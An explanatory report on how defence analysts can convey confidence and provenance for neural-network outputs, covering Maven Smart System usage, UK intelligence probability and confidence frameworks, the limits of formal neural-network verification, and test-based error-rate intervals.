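# Communicating confidence and provenance for neural-network outputs in defence analysis without formal error bounds

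## Neural networks in defence analysis and what must be said about their outputs

Defence and intelligence organisations use neural networks to find objects in imagery, sort incoming reports and draft summaries. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights rather than hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts those weights until the program does well on example data. A large language model is a neural network that is trained on text and writes answers, summaries and reports. Operators, the analysts and service members who work directly with these outputs, pass some of these outputs on to the commanders, officials and ministers who make decisions. At some point in this process, someone has to state how far the output can be relied on.

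The maker of a simple instrument, such as a pressure gauge, quotes a tolerance. Nobody can calculate an equivalent for a neural network of the size now in use. To describe how far an output can be trusted, analysts have to rely on weaker means: test results, the scores that networks attach to their own outputs, records of where an output came from, the standing of the data and the model, and agreed terms for expressing doubt.

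### The Maven Smart System in 2026

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military, shows how far this kind of software has spread. It grew out of an older Pentagon effort called Project Maven. According to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026), it combines object detection from drone video with satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and supply data.

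About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026. By 22 September the number had passed 100,000, a senior Pentagon official told a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, began on 28 February. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the first day's total at more than 1,000. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used the language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in those first 24 hours.

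Maven is also becoming permanent. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered the department to make it a program of record by the end of the fiscal year. Stanley has counted "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems that it replaced (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*), and it now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). From 1 October the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon of the commands it listed, under a Pentagon contract capped at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Harper (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, that the Coast Guard had included Maven in its updated force plan.

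All of these figures count users, targets, systems or dollars. In Harper's account of the September conference, neither official gave an error rate for the object detection, and the total of 13,000 cannot be used to work out how many strikes began with a network's detection. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems largely performed their tasks as programmed. That is an odd standard for a neural network, since nobody programmed its judgements in the ordinary sense, and it does not establish how often those judgements were right.

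Kane and Chaudhry argue that evaluation has fallen behind. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires adoption of the most advanced new models within 30 days of release and set up a board that can waive testing requirements not written into law. Their article is a commentary arguing for a position, but the 30-day rule alone means operators will often use a model before there is much of a track record to cite.

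### One output, from sensor to decision

In British doctrine, intelligence work is a cycle of four steps, defined in the UK government's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations*. Direction means identifying what information is needed, setting priorities and allocating collection assets. In collection, specialists and agencies gather data and deliver it to a unit that can process it. Processing, which includes analysis and assessment, converts the data into intelligence. Dissemination gets the intelligence to the user at the right time and in a suitable form.

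Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) note in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study commissioned by two British intelligence bodies, that all four steps may run at once. They say AI outputs enter at collection or processing. In either case, all-source analysts, who weigh every kind of intelligence on a question together, must put the output in context. The organisation that produces the assessment also remains responsible for evaluating technical measures such as error rates and can't leave that to the model's supplier.

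In a hypothetical case, a minister wants to know whether a neighbouring state is moving missiles towards a border. A satellite photographs a wooded site beside a road. A neural network trained on labelled pictures of launchers and other vehicles draws a box around a long vehicle in the image and labels it "missile launcher" with a score of 0.92. An imagery analyst looks at the box, finds the label plausible and writes a short report.

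The all-source desk already holds forty other reports about the site, including intercepts, an informant's account and some older assessments. A large language model condenses all the reports into one page. The all-source analyst reads the page, checks a few of the reports behind it and writes a paragraph for the minister.

By then the 0.92 has passed through an imagery report, a machine summary and an assessment, and the minister will probably never see it. The result can mislead even if nobody makes a mistake. For example, one of the forty reports might mention a "probable launcher" only because its author had heard about the network's detection. The language model's summary could then accurately state that imagery and other reporting agree, and the minister would see one piece of evidence presented as two. Hughes and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate in unforeseen ways when one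 model's output becomes another's input.

### Scores, bounds, intervals and provenance

The 0.92 is a confidence score, a number that a model attaches to its own output. In a typical detector the last stage of the network produces a raw number z for the label "launcher", and a fixed formula squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The detector converts a raw value of 2.44 into a score of 0.92. Training raises the score for pictures of launchers and lowers it for pictures of other things. The formula does not guarantee that the score matches a real-world frequency. The detector is calibrated at this point if 92 of every 100 vehicles that receive this score are launchers, but the screen would show the same 0.92 if only 60 were.

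A formal error bound would be a much stronger thing: a mathematical proof that the network's output cannot be wrong by more than a stated amount for any input in a stated set. Write f(x) for the network's output on an input x, y(x) for the correct answer, S for the set and ε for the amount. The bound is then the statement

|f(x) − y(x)| ≤ ε for every x in S.

Such a bound holds for every member of S, with no rare exceptions, so a commander could rely on it even against an enemy who searches for exceptions. For the launcher detector, S would have to contain every image the satellite might take of the region. No one can list all those images, let alone the correct answer for each, and even for far smaller sets, the computation becomes too large for the available machines as networks grow.

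Analysts can compute a confidence interval, a range calculated from a sample to estimate a true value. Suppose testers run the detector on 200 images known to contain launchers, and it detects launchers in 180 of them. The measured detection rate is 90%, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 93%. The 95% means that if testers repeatedly drew fresh samples and calculated a range from each in the same way, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true rate.

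This interval describes a rate over many images and does not give a probability for the vehicle beside the road. It also applies in the field only if the images there resemble the test images. If an opponent starts draping launchers in a new kind of netting, that condition no longer holds, and the analysts probably will not know. Such a mismatch between test data and the data encountered in use is called distribution shift.

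Provenance is the record of where an output came from: its sources, the model, the processing steps and the people involved. For the box on the image, the record would include the satellite, the time of the pass, the corrections applied to the picture, the version of the network and the analyst who reviewed the result. For the one-page summary, it would list the reports the language model received and link each sentence to the reports it came from. A complete record would let a careful reader discover that the "other reporting" came from the same detection, but it would not establish that the vehicle was a launcher.

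"Confidence" means different things in a neural network's confidence score, a confidence interval and the confidence rating of an intelligence assessment. An analyst who writes that "confidence is 92%" could mean any of the three.

### How likely is it, and how good is the basis?

The minister who reads the finished paragraph wants to know how likely it is that a launcher was there and how good the basis for that judgement is. British practice is to answer these questions separately, using two frameworks described in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

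Likelihood, the assessed probability that a statement is true, goes on the Probability Yardstick, which has seven ranges.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

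Analysts express probability in words, not percentages. The UK government explains that most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The yardstick assigns each word a probability range so that readers understand it as the analyst intended.

Copying the 0.92 score across to the yardstick would be a mistake. The yardstick is for expressing the analyst's own judgement on all the evidence, including what the vehicle looks like to a trained eye, what the other reports contain and how common launchers are in that area. The score is only one input to that judgement, so an analyst could reasonably look at a 0.92 and write "realistic possibility". The score also has no matching term, because "highly likely" stops at about 90% and "almost certain" starts at about 95%.

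The basis of the judgement gets an Analytical Confidence Rating of high, moderate or low. Analysts choose it with an evaluation tool that has three criteria:

- Information Base covers the information and sources on which the assessment rests. For the launcher that might be a single image and a pile of reports of mixed quality.
- Analytical Rigour concerns how the analysts examined the information, for instance whether anyone seriously considered that the vehicle was a timber lorry or a decoy.
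- Complexity and Volatility concerns the subject itself, including how fast the situation is changing. A mobile launcher can be gone within the hour.

A short statement accompanies the rating and explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, what could increase confidence. For the running example, the judgement, rating and statement together might read: "It is likely that a mobile missile launcher was at the site on 3 June. Analytical confidence is low. The judgement rests mainly on one image, and nobody has tested the detection software on camouflaged vehicles. A second image from another angle would help."

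Likelihood and analytic confidence can change independently. A second, sharper image might leave the likelihood at "likely" but raise the confidence rating to moderate, because the judgement would now be harder to overturn. The March 2025 text has no rule for including a network's score or error rate in either framework, so analysts must use their own judgement.

### Why British assessments state their limits

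The insistence on stating limits comes from the Iraq war. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, drawing on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the senior body that approves national intelligence judgements. Lord Butler's 2004 review found that the drafters had tried hard to keep each statement within the JIC's judgements. But according to excerpts printed in the Los Angeles Times (2004), "warnings were lost about the limited intelligence base" as the material moved from the assessments into the dossier. The review called this "a serious weakness" (quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy).

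Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, traced how the certainty grew. In his foreword to the dossier, Tony Blair wrote that he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Iraq was still making chemical and biological weapons. The JIC had made the narrower judgement that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological *agents*. Experts in the Defence Intelligence Staff questioned how firmly the dossier stated some of its judgements, and two recorded their reservations in written minutes. The Inquiry found no evidence that other members of the JIC knew of those minutes at the time.

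Another of the Inquiry's findings is closer to the problem of the 0.92. Government officials had extrapolated from UN inspectors' records to estimate how much weapons material the inspectors could not account for, and had advised that it was "inherently difficult to arrive at precise figures". Ministers' statements increasingly presented the revised estimates as the benchmark for judging Iraq, and the officials' caveat was lost as the figures continued to be used.

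Sir John Scarlett, who chaired the JIC when it produced the dossier, told the Inquiry that since Butler's report the front page of every assessment has carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence, next to the key judgements. His evidence appears in the chapter *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*. After the report, the government also created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office maintains the yardstick and a set of common standards. Hughes and colleagues list these standards as requiring analysis to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. It is hard for a neural network to meet the "auditable" standard, because an auditor can read every one of its weights and still not learn why it put a box around a particular vehicle.

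In 2002 the caveats existed, but people lost them while turning one document into another. A language model that condenses forty reports into a page does the same kind of work much faster, and qualifying clauses are easy to cut when space is short. In the launcher case, the minister needs to see one short clause saying that the finding rests on a single image and a detector that nobody has tried on camouflaged vehicles.

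## Why formal error bounds are out of reach for large networks

Neural network verification proves or refutes a stated property of a network for every input in a stated set. Researchers have built more than a dozen tools for it, and on small networks these tools give certainty about inputs that nobody has tested. They do not do this for the networks that analysts now use, for two reasons. First, the computation becomes too large as networks grow. Second, for a task such as finding missile launchers, nobody can write down the property to be proved, so even a vastly faster computer would not give the commander a bound on error.

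### What a verifier has to decide

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, set out the standard form of the problem. Let f be the network, X a set of allowed inputs and ψ a property of the output. The verifier has to decide whether

ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X.

The verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in X for which the property fails. Finding one refutes the property and gives the user an input to examine, while showing that none can exist proves the property. Often the verifier runs out of time or memory before it does either, and the user doesn't learn whether the property holds.

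Most research concerns local robustness, which means that the network's label for a correctly labelled image stays the same when every pixel value may change by at most ε. For the launcher detector, a successful proof would support a statement such as "For this photograph, changing any or all pixels by up to one brightness level does not make the software drop the label 'missile launcher'." This is far narrower than a bound on the detector's errors across a region, because it covers only slightly altered versions of one photograph.

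Even this neighbourhood contains too many images to test one at a time. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are up to 3^3072 possible images, which is more than 10^1,465. A verifier therefore has to analyse the whole set at once.

### Intervals and the slack they create

The cheapest way to do this is interval bound propagation. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b and usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(v) = max(v, 0). Suppose the inputs to a layer lie between l and u. Write W⁺ for the matrix with its negative entries set to zero and W⁻ for the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. The outputs of y = Wx + b then lie between

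lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

The smallest output comes from pairing positive weights with the smallest inputs and negative weights with the largest, and the largest comes from the reverse. ReLU then turns each limit into max(limit, 0), and the calculation repeats for the next layer. One pass through the network gives a range that certainly contains every possible output.

The range is usually much too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin show why with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. The formulas give a range of −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂, which is correct, and then a range of −4 to 4 for z. But z equals 2x₁, so it can only lie between −2 and 2. For z to reach 4, y₁ and y₂ would both have to equal 2, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Reducing y₁ and y₂ to two separate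 ranges discards this constraint.

If the property to prove were "z never exceeds 3", it would be true, and interval propagation could not prove it.

Depth widens the gap between the true and calculated ranges. Each repetition of the same pair of layers doubles the true range but quadruples the calculated one. After ten repetitions, or 20 layers, the true limits are −1,024 and 1,024, while the calculated limits of −1,048,576 and 1,048,576 are still valid but too wide to be useful.

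Something similar happens in trained networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin compared a tighter method with a version that used plain intervals for some intermediate steps, testing both on handwritten-digit classifiers with 256-unit layers. The lower bounds agreed to within a rounding error with two layers, but the gap reached 5.64 with four layers and 792 with six. The tighter method also overestimates the range, so the looser bounds were at least that far from the true values. No one can use a bound that is off by hundreds to tell which of two labels scores higher when the scores differ by a few points.

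### Straight lines and case splits

CROWN, the tighter method, keeps each quantity as a formula in the original inputs for as long as possible. In the small example, it simplifies (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) to 2x₁ and so gets the exact range. ReLU is difficult to handle this way because it has a kink at zero, which a linear formula cannot represent.

If a unit's input v is always positive, ReLU leaves it alone, and if v is always negative, ReLU gives zero. Neither case causes trouble. If v can fall on either side of zero, between l < 0 and u > 0, CROWN traps the kinked curve between two straight lines:

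λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), with λ chosen between 0 and 1.

For a unit whose input lies between −2 and 2, the upper line is (v + 2)/2. At v = 0 this line gives 1, although the true value is 0. Every undecided unit adds some error of this kind because its bounds are straight lines. CROWN substitutes these lines backwards from the output to the input and ends with one linear formula below the network's output and one above. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts each λ to make the final range as narrow as it can.

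When the range is still too wide, a verifier can use branch and bound. It picks an undecided unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where v is at least zero and one where v is negative. ReLU is a straight line within each case, so that unit no longer adds slack. The verifier recomputes the bounds for both cases, discards any case where the new bounds prove the property, and splits the rest further.

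Given unlimited time, this procedure always reaches an answer for a ReLU network, but each split can double the number of cases. Thirty undecided units can produce more than a billion cases, and a large image network has millions of units. Looser bounds leave more units undecided, which gives the verifier more cases to check.

### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in their 2017 paper introducing the Reluplex verifier that the robustness problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that the proof translates 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause has a form such as "a or b or not c".

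A 3-SAT formula can be translated into a ReLU network whose inputs are the formula's variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) then equals 1 when the clause "a or b or not c" fails and 0 when it holds. The network adds up one such unit per clause and uses a few more units to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Some input brings the total to zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and through it thousands of scheduling, routing and design problems for which nobody has found a fast method in decades.

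This is a statement about the worst case. Every known method that always gives a definite answer takes, on some networks, time that grows exponentially with network size, but a particular network may not be hard to verify.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports good evidence on this point from the field's annual competition. One test set consists of 100 networks built directly from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. Another uses the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each has 300 ReLU units, so in principle a verifier might face 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Early attempts at these queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds each.

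The complexity result makes a general solution very unlikely. It should not be the whole argument, although people sometimes cite it as if it were, because whether a given detector is out of reach depends on how tight the bounds are and how many units they leave undecided. Both have to be measured by experiment.

### How large a network verifiers could handle in 2026

The 2026 competition covered 553 networks and 3,618 instances, each consisting of one network, one property and one time limit. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost, and most tools used a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the straight-line bounds and case splits described above. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

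That percentage describes a set of problems that the field chose for itself. The results for individual networks are more informative.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per instance | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
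| Image classifier, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, so the last row need not contradict the claim that size is the obstacle. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters (the numbers fixed in training) as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved every property it was given. The VGG16 instances range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values, and when only a few values can change, most units stay on one side of zero and need no splitting. It also helps that VGG16 is built from ReLU and other simple operations. The benchmark's description does not give the size of the change allowed in each pixel.

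The vision transformers are a harder case for their size. A transformer weights each part of its input by its relevance to the other parts. This step, called attention, multiplies computed quantities together, and straight lines fit such products badly. These transformers have two or three layers and work on 32-by-32-pixel images, and their designers had already simplified them to make them easier to verify. Each instance allowed every pixel value to move by 1/255, about one brightness level. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this set, left out images that a basic method could already verify and images for which an attack had found a counterexample, so the result of 123 out of 200 is for deliberately difficult cases.

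A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200. The set contains almost no properties known to be false, so it might not expose a verifier that wrongly declares everything proved. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track, and another tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94. A reported proof is therefore only as reliable as the verifier, which is software and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs from every tool as a longer-term goal.

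The nearest comparison to the launcher detector is a small object detector derived from a design called YOLO. The property to be proved is that, however the image changes within the allowed limits, the detector still places at least one box on the same object with a score above a threshold. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 instances. The benchmark's proposers had replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one, and the images are 52 by 52 pixels, whereas a satellite scene can easily contain millions of pixels.

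### Language models

Formal error bounds are much further out of reach for the network that condenses forty reports into a page. The competition includes a set of sentence classifiers, but it uses a language model only to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The networks to verify are small classifiers with about 4,000 parameters that take those 30 numbers as input, so the results don't cover the language model itself. Even for these classifiers, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 properties.

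*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes a direct attempt at formal bounds for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. The method tries to certify that the model's next token (a word or a piece of one) stays the same when the numerical vectors that represent the text shift slightly. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples.

The method falls short of a formal bound because it estimates how the output responds to small shifts and then widens the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5 it certified 54% of the samples, but sampling and attacks showed that some certificates were wrong. Raising the factor to 2 removed all the known failures but reduced the certified share by 14 percentage points. Choosing a factor because no failure turned up is good engineering, but it is not a proof. The result also concerns one token,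 whereas a one-page summary contains several hundred, each of which depends on those before it. GPT-2 is also tiny by later standards, since GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many.

Text poses its own difficulty, which Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) explain with a counting argument in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n possible texts of length n. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. A bundle of forty reports might run to 20,000 tokens, and there are more than 10^94,000 possible texts of that length. Agarwal and colleagues show that a verifier that can only feed texts to a model and read the answers must, in the worst case, try a number of texts proportional to the number possible.

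The argument covers only verifiers that treat the model as a black box, so it does not rule out the methods above, which look inside the network. A huge number of inputs, such as the 3^3072 images counted earlier, does not by itself prevent these methods from working, because one calculation can cover a continuous range. But that works for images because each image has a natural neighbourhood of pictures that look the same to a person, and text has no equivalent. Inserting the word "not" into an intercept changes one token and reverses the meaning, while rewriting a whole paragraph may change nothing important. A small ball around the numerical vectors of a text probably contains no other text, so a proof about that ball would provide very little information about how the model handles a differently worded report.

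According to Agarwal and colleagues, verification is practical only when some compact rule, such as a fixed grammar, describes the permitted inputs. A standard message format with a few fields might meet that condition, but an informant's account would not.

### Exact bounds from TU Wien

*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) presents a result that sounds close to what a commander wants. The method assumes that the uncertain input has a known probability distribution, and calculates guaranteed limits on the distribution of the output. For every value y, it gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the output is at most y. With enough computation, the two bounds can be brought as close together as desired.

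The method relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided regions and applies a single linear formula within each. For each region, it finds the part where the output is at most y and calculates how much of the input probability falls there. When the input distribution has a suitable form, these amounts add up to the exact probability that the output is at most y. For other distributions, and for networks that use smooth curves in place of ReLU, the method bounds the original function above and below with simpler ones.

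The worked example is a network with three layers of 12 units that identifies species of iris from two measurements of the flower. The other two test problems also use small standard datasets, on wine and diabetes. The obstacle to scaling up is the number of regions, which can grow on the order of n^(dL) for a network with d inputs and L layers of at most n units. For the iris network that is 12^6, or about three million. With the same three layers and a 32-by-32 colour image as input, it is 12^9,216, a number with nearly 10,000 digits. These figures are upper bounds, and actual networks may have far fewer regions, but that could still be too many to compute.

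Daniel Kapla says in TU Wien Informatics' *Quantifying Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2025) that an AI like ChatGPT "is much too complex for this method" and that analysing it would take an unimaginable amount of computing power.

Even with enough computing power, the limits would hold only for the assumed distribution of inputs, and nobody knows the distribution of future satellite images of a country trying to hide its launchers. The limits would also describe the network's outputs without showing whether they are correct, since even a network that labels every long vehicle a launcher has a well-defined output distribution.

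### No formula defines a launcher

The formal error bound |f(x) − y(x)| ≤ ε contains the correct answer, y(x), so proving it requires a mathematical definition of y that covers every image in the set. *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes by Bollig (2026), gives the example of an animal classifier. The classifier is correct if it recognises a dog as a dog and a cat as a cat, but it is extremely hard to define when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network.

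Organisations train networks on labelled pictures of launchers because no rule written by a programmer works. For example, the rule "a vehicle longer than 12 metres with a cylinder on top" would include fuel tankers and miss any launcher under a tarpaulin.

Verification researchers have responded by proving properties that they can define, above all robustness. This is a reasonable choice, but a robustness proof does not show that a label is correct. Suppose the detector labels a timber lorry "missile launcher" with a score of 0.92. A verifier might prove that no small change to the pixels alters the label. The proof would be correct, but it would show only that the network makes the same mistake on slightly altered images. The competition's vision transformers label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and proving that one of their answers is robust does not raise that figure.

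These proofs also cover much smaller changes than the ones that matter in the field. One of the competition's sets allows the camera to move, which is closer to real conditions than altering pixels independently. It limits the movement to about a hundredth of a millimetre of travel, or a few ten-thousandths of a degree of rotation. A satellite returning to the wooded site may photograph it from an angle many degrees different, with different shadows and perhaps snow on the ground.

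Some researchers try to define larger changes by training a second network to produce them. In a competition set built this way, the second network slants images of handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 instances. A network could similarly be trained to add camouflage netting to images of launchers. The proof would then cover the netting that this network can produce, and only a test could show whether an opponent's netting resembles it.

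Some partial specifications need no definition of a launcher. For example, rotating a satellite image by 90 degrees should not change the label, since the view from above has no natural "up". In 2026 the competition introduced a new format for writing properties, which allows statements that compare a network's outputs for two inputs. Proving such properties would rule out some kinds of obvious errors, and failures are informative. One new set asked whether the outputs of collision-avoidance networks change in a consistent direction. Five tools attempted its 50 properties, and four of them each found counterexamples to all 50. But no list of such properties can fully specify what it means for the vehicle in the box to be a launcher.

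### A proof about a different program

Even a sound proof of the right property may not apply to the software an analyst uses. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round after every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, raising the input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to 0.93749994. In a large network, such discrepancies can accumulate until a property proved for exact arithmetic no longer holds when the software runs.

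One remedy is to verify the code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight leading software verifiers on 912 examples, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the examples and a wrong one on 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ordinary risk. Engineers usually convert a network into another file format before verifying it, and the conversion may change how the network pads the edges of an image or orders the data. The certificate then applies to a different network from the one in use. The paper's software defines the network once, in the proof checker Lean, and uses that definition both to run the network and to check certificates from other tools. It still relies on unverified code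 for fast calculations on graphics processors, which it marks as an explicit assumption. For the launcher detector, the steps that crop, sharpen and rescale each satellite image before it reaches the network would need the same treatment.

### The case for verification

Verification can still be useful to defence organisations. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped to fund the competition report. The case for verification is strongest for small components. The aerospace company Collins supplied three networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters that estimate how much working life remains in an aircraft part. Engineers can specify what they want from these networks, for example that the estimate should fall within a given range when the sensor readings fall within theirs. Seven tools settled all 62 instances.

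An imagery system could also contain components like this. A small network might use a few readings, such as cloud cover and sun angle, to decide whether an image is good enough to pass to the detector. A verifier could prove that the network never passes an image when cloud cover exceeds a set limit. The commander would then have a guarantee about that step, and the organisation could describe the step as verified, provided that nobody applied the word to the detector as well.

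A second line of work spreads the computation over several processors. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two methods, each on two graphics processors. Splitting both the weights and the working matrices nearly halved the peak memory on each processor, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but loosened the bounds in deeper networks. Splitting only the stored weights left the bounds identical to the last digit and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. With this second method they completed a proof for an image classifier with 100 categories. They also found that during case splitting, most of the memory goes to the adjustable slopes that α-CROWN keeps for each unit, which neither method addresses. Extra processors help, but capacity grows only in proportion to their number, while the number of cases can double with every split.

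Compositional methods break up the network instead. One proof shows that the first half of the network always produces values in some range R, and another shows that the second half behaves properly for every input in R. Each proof is smaller than one covering the whole network. If R is described by separate limits on each value, the description loses the connections between the values, and the example with y₁ and y₂ shows how much that can weaken the result. A more detailed description keeps the connections but is harder to compute with.

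Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. The 2026 competition included classifiers trained this way on a standard set of small photographs. One labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66% would stay correctly labelled if pixel values changed by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design was correct on 57% and provably so on 35%. An agency that wanted a provable launcher detector might therefore have to accept one that misses more launchers.

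The most surprising entry was Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It came second in both tracks. In the main track it settled 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers, while the winner gave one. Building a leading verifier used to take a research group years. If AI systems can now do much of that work, better tools will probably arrive faster than they have in the past, and proof checkers such as Lean offer a way to trust their results without trusting the code that produced them.

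Faster progress would mostly help with the computation. Verifiers may be able to handle detectors of realistic size within a few years, at least for small changes around a single image, and it would be unwise to plan on the assumption that they cannot. The missing definition of a launcher is a separate problem that none of these approaches tries to solve. Some verification teams already accept weaker assurance for large networks. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, includes an option that scales to larger networks by replacing proof with a statistical guarantee.

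## Error rates and intervals measured from test data

Testers can measure how often a network is wrong without looking inside it. They give it images whose contents they already know, count the mistakes and calculate how far the measured error rate might be from the true one. This works for a network of any size and needs no definition of a launcher beyond the labels experts put on the test images.

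### Intervals for a hit rate

The 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 93% for a detector that finds 180 of 200 launchers comes from the Wilson formula. With p for the measured hit rate (0.9) and n for the sample size (200), the two ends of the interval are

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The exact result is 0.851 to 0.934.

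Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives nearly the same answer here but fails when the detector makes no mistakes. For 200 launchers found out of 200, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the detection rate is certain. The Wilson interval runs from 98% to 100%.

More data narrows the interval slowly. With four times as many images and the same hit rate (720 out of 800), the interval is about 88% to 92%, half as wide as before.

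When a test produces no errors, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is r, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives approximately 3/n. After 300 error-free trials, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. To support a claim of one error in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 error-free trials, and hardly any agency has that many independent pictures of an opponent's launchers.

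### How often an alert is right

A commander who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is that a launcher is there. Calculating this requires the hit rate, which is the share of launchers that trigger an alert, together with the false alarm rate and the base rate, which is how common launchers are in the area searched.

Suppose a satellite image of a region is cut into 10,000 tiles, 20 of which contain a launcher. The detector has a 90% hit rate and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other tiles.

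| | Launcher in tile | No launcher in tile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 100 | 118 |
| No alert | 2 | 9,880 | 9,882 |

Only 18 of the 118 alerts are right, or about 15%. With h for the hit rate, f for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate, the general formula is

share of alerts that are right = hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

The base rate matters enormously. If one tile in ten contained a launcher, the same detector's alerts would be right 91% of the time.

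The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, names these quantities. Recall is the share of real launchers that the detector finds (90% here), precision is the share of alerts that are right (15%), and accuracy is the share of all answers that are right (99%). A supplier could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, but a program that never raised an alert would be 99.8% accurate.

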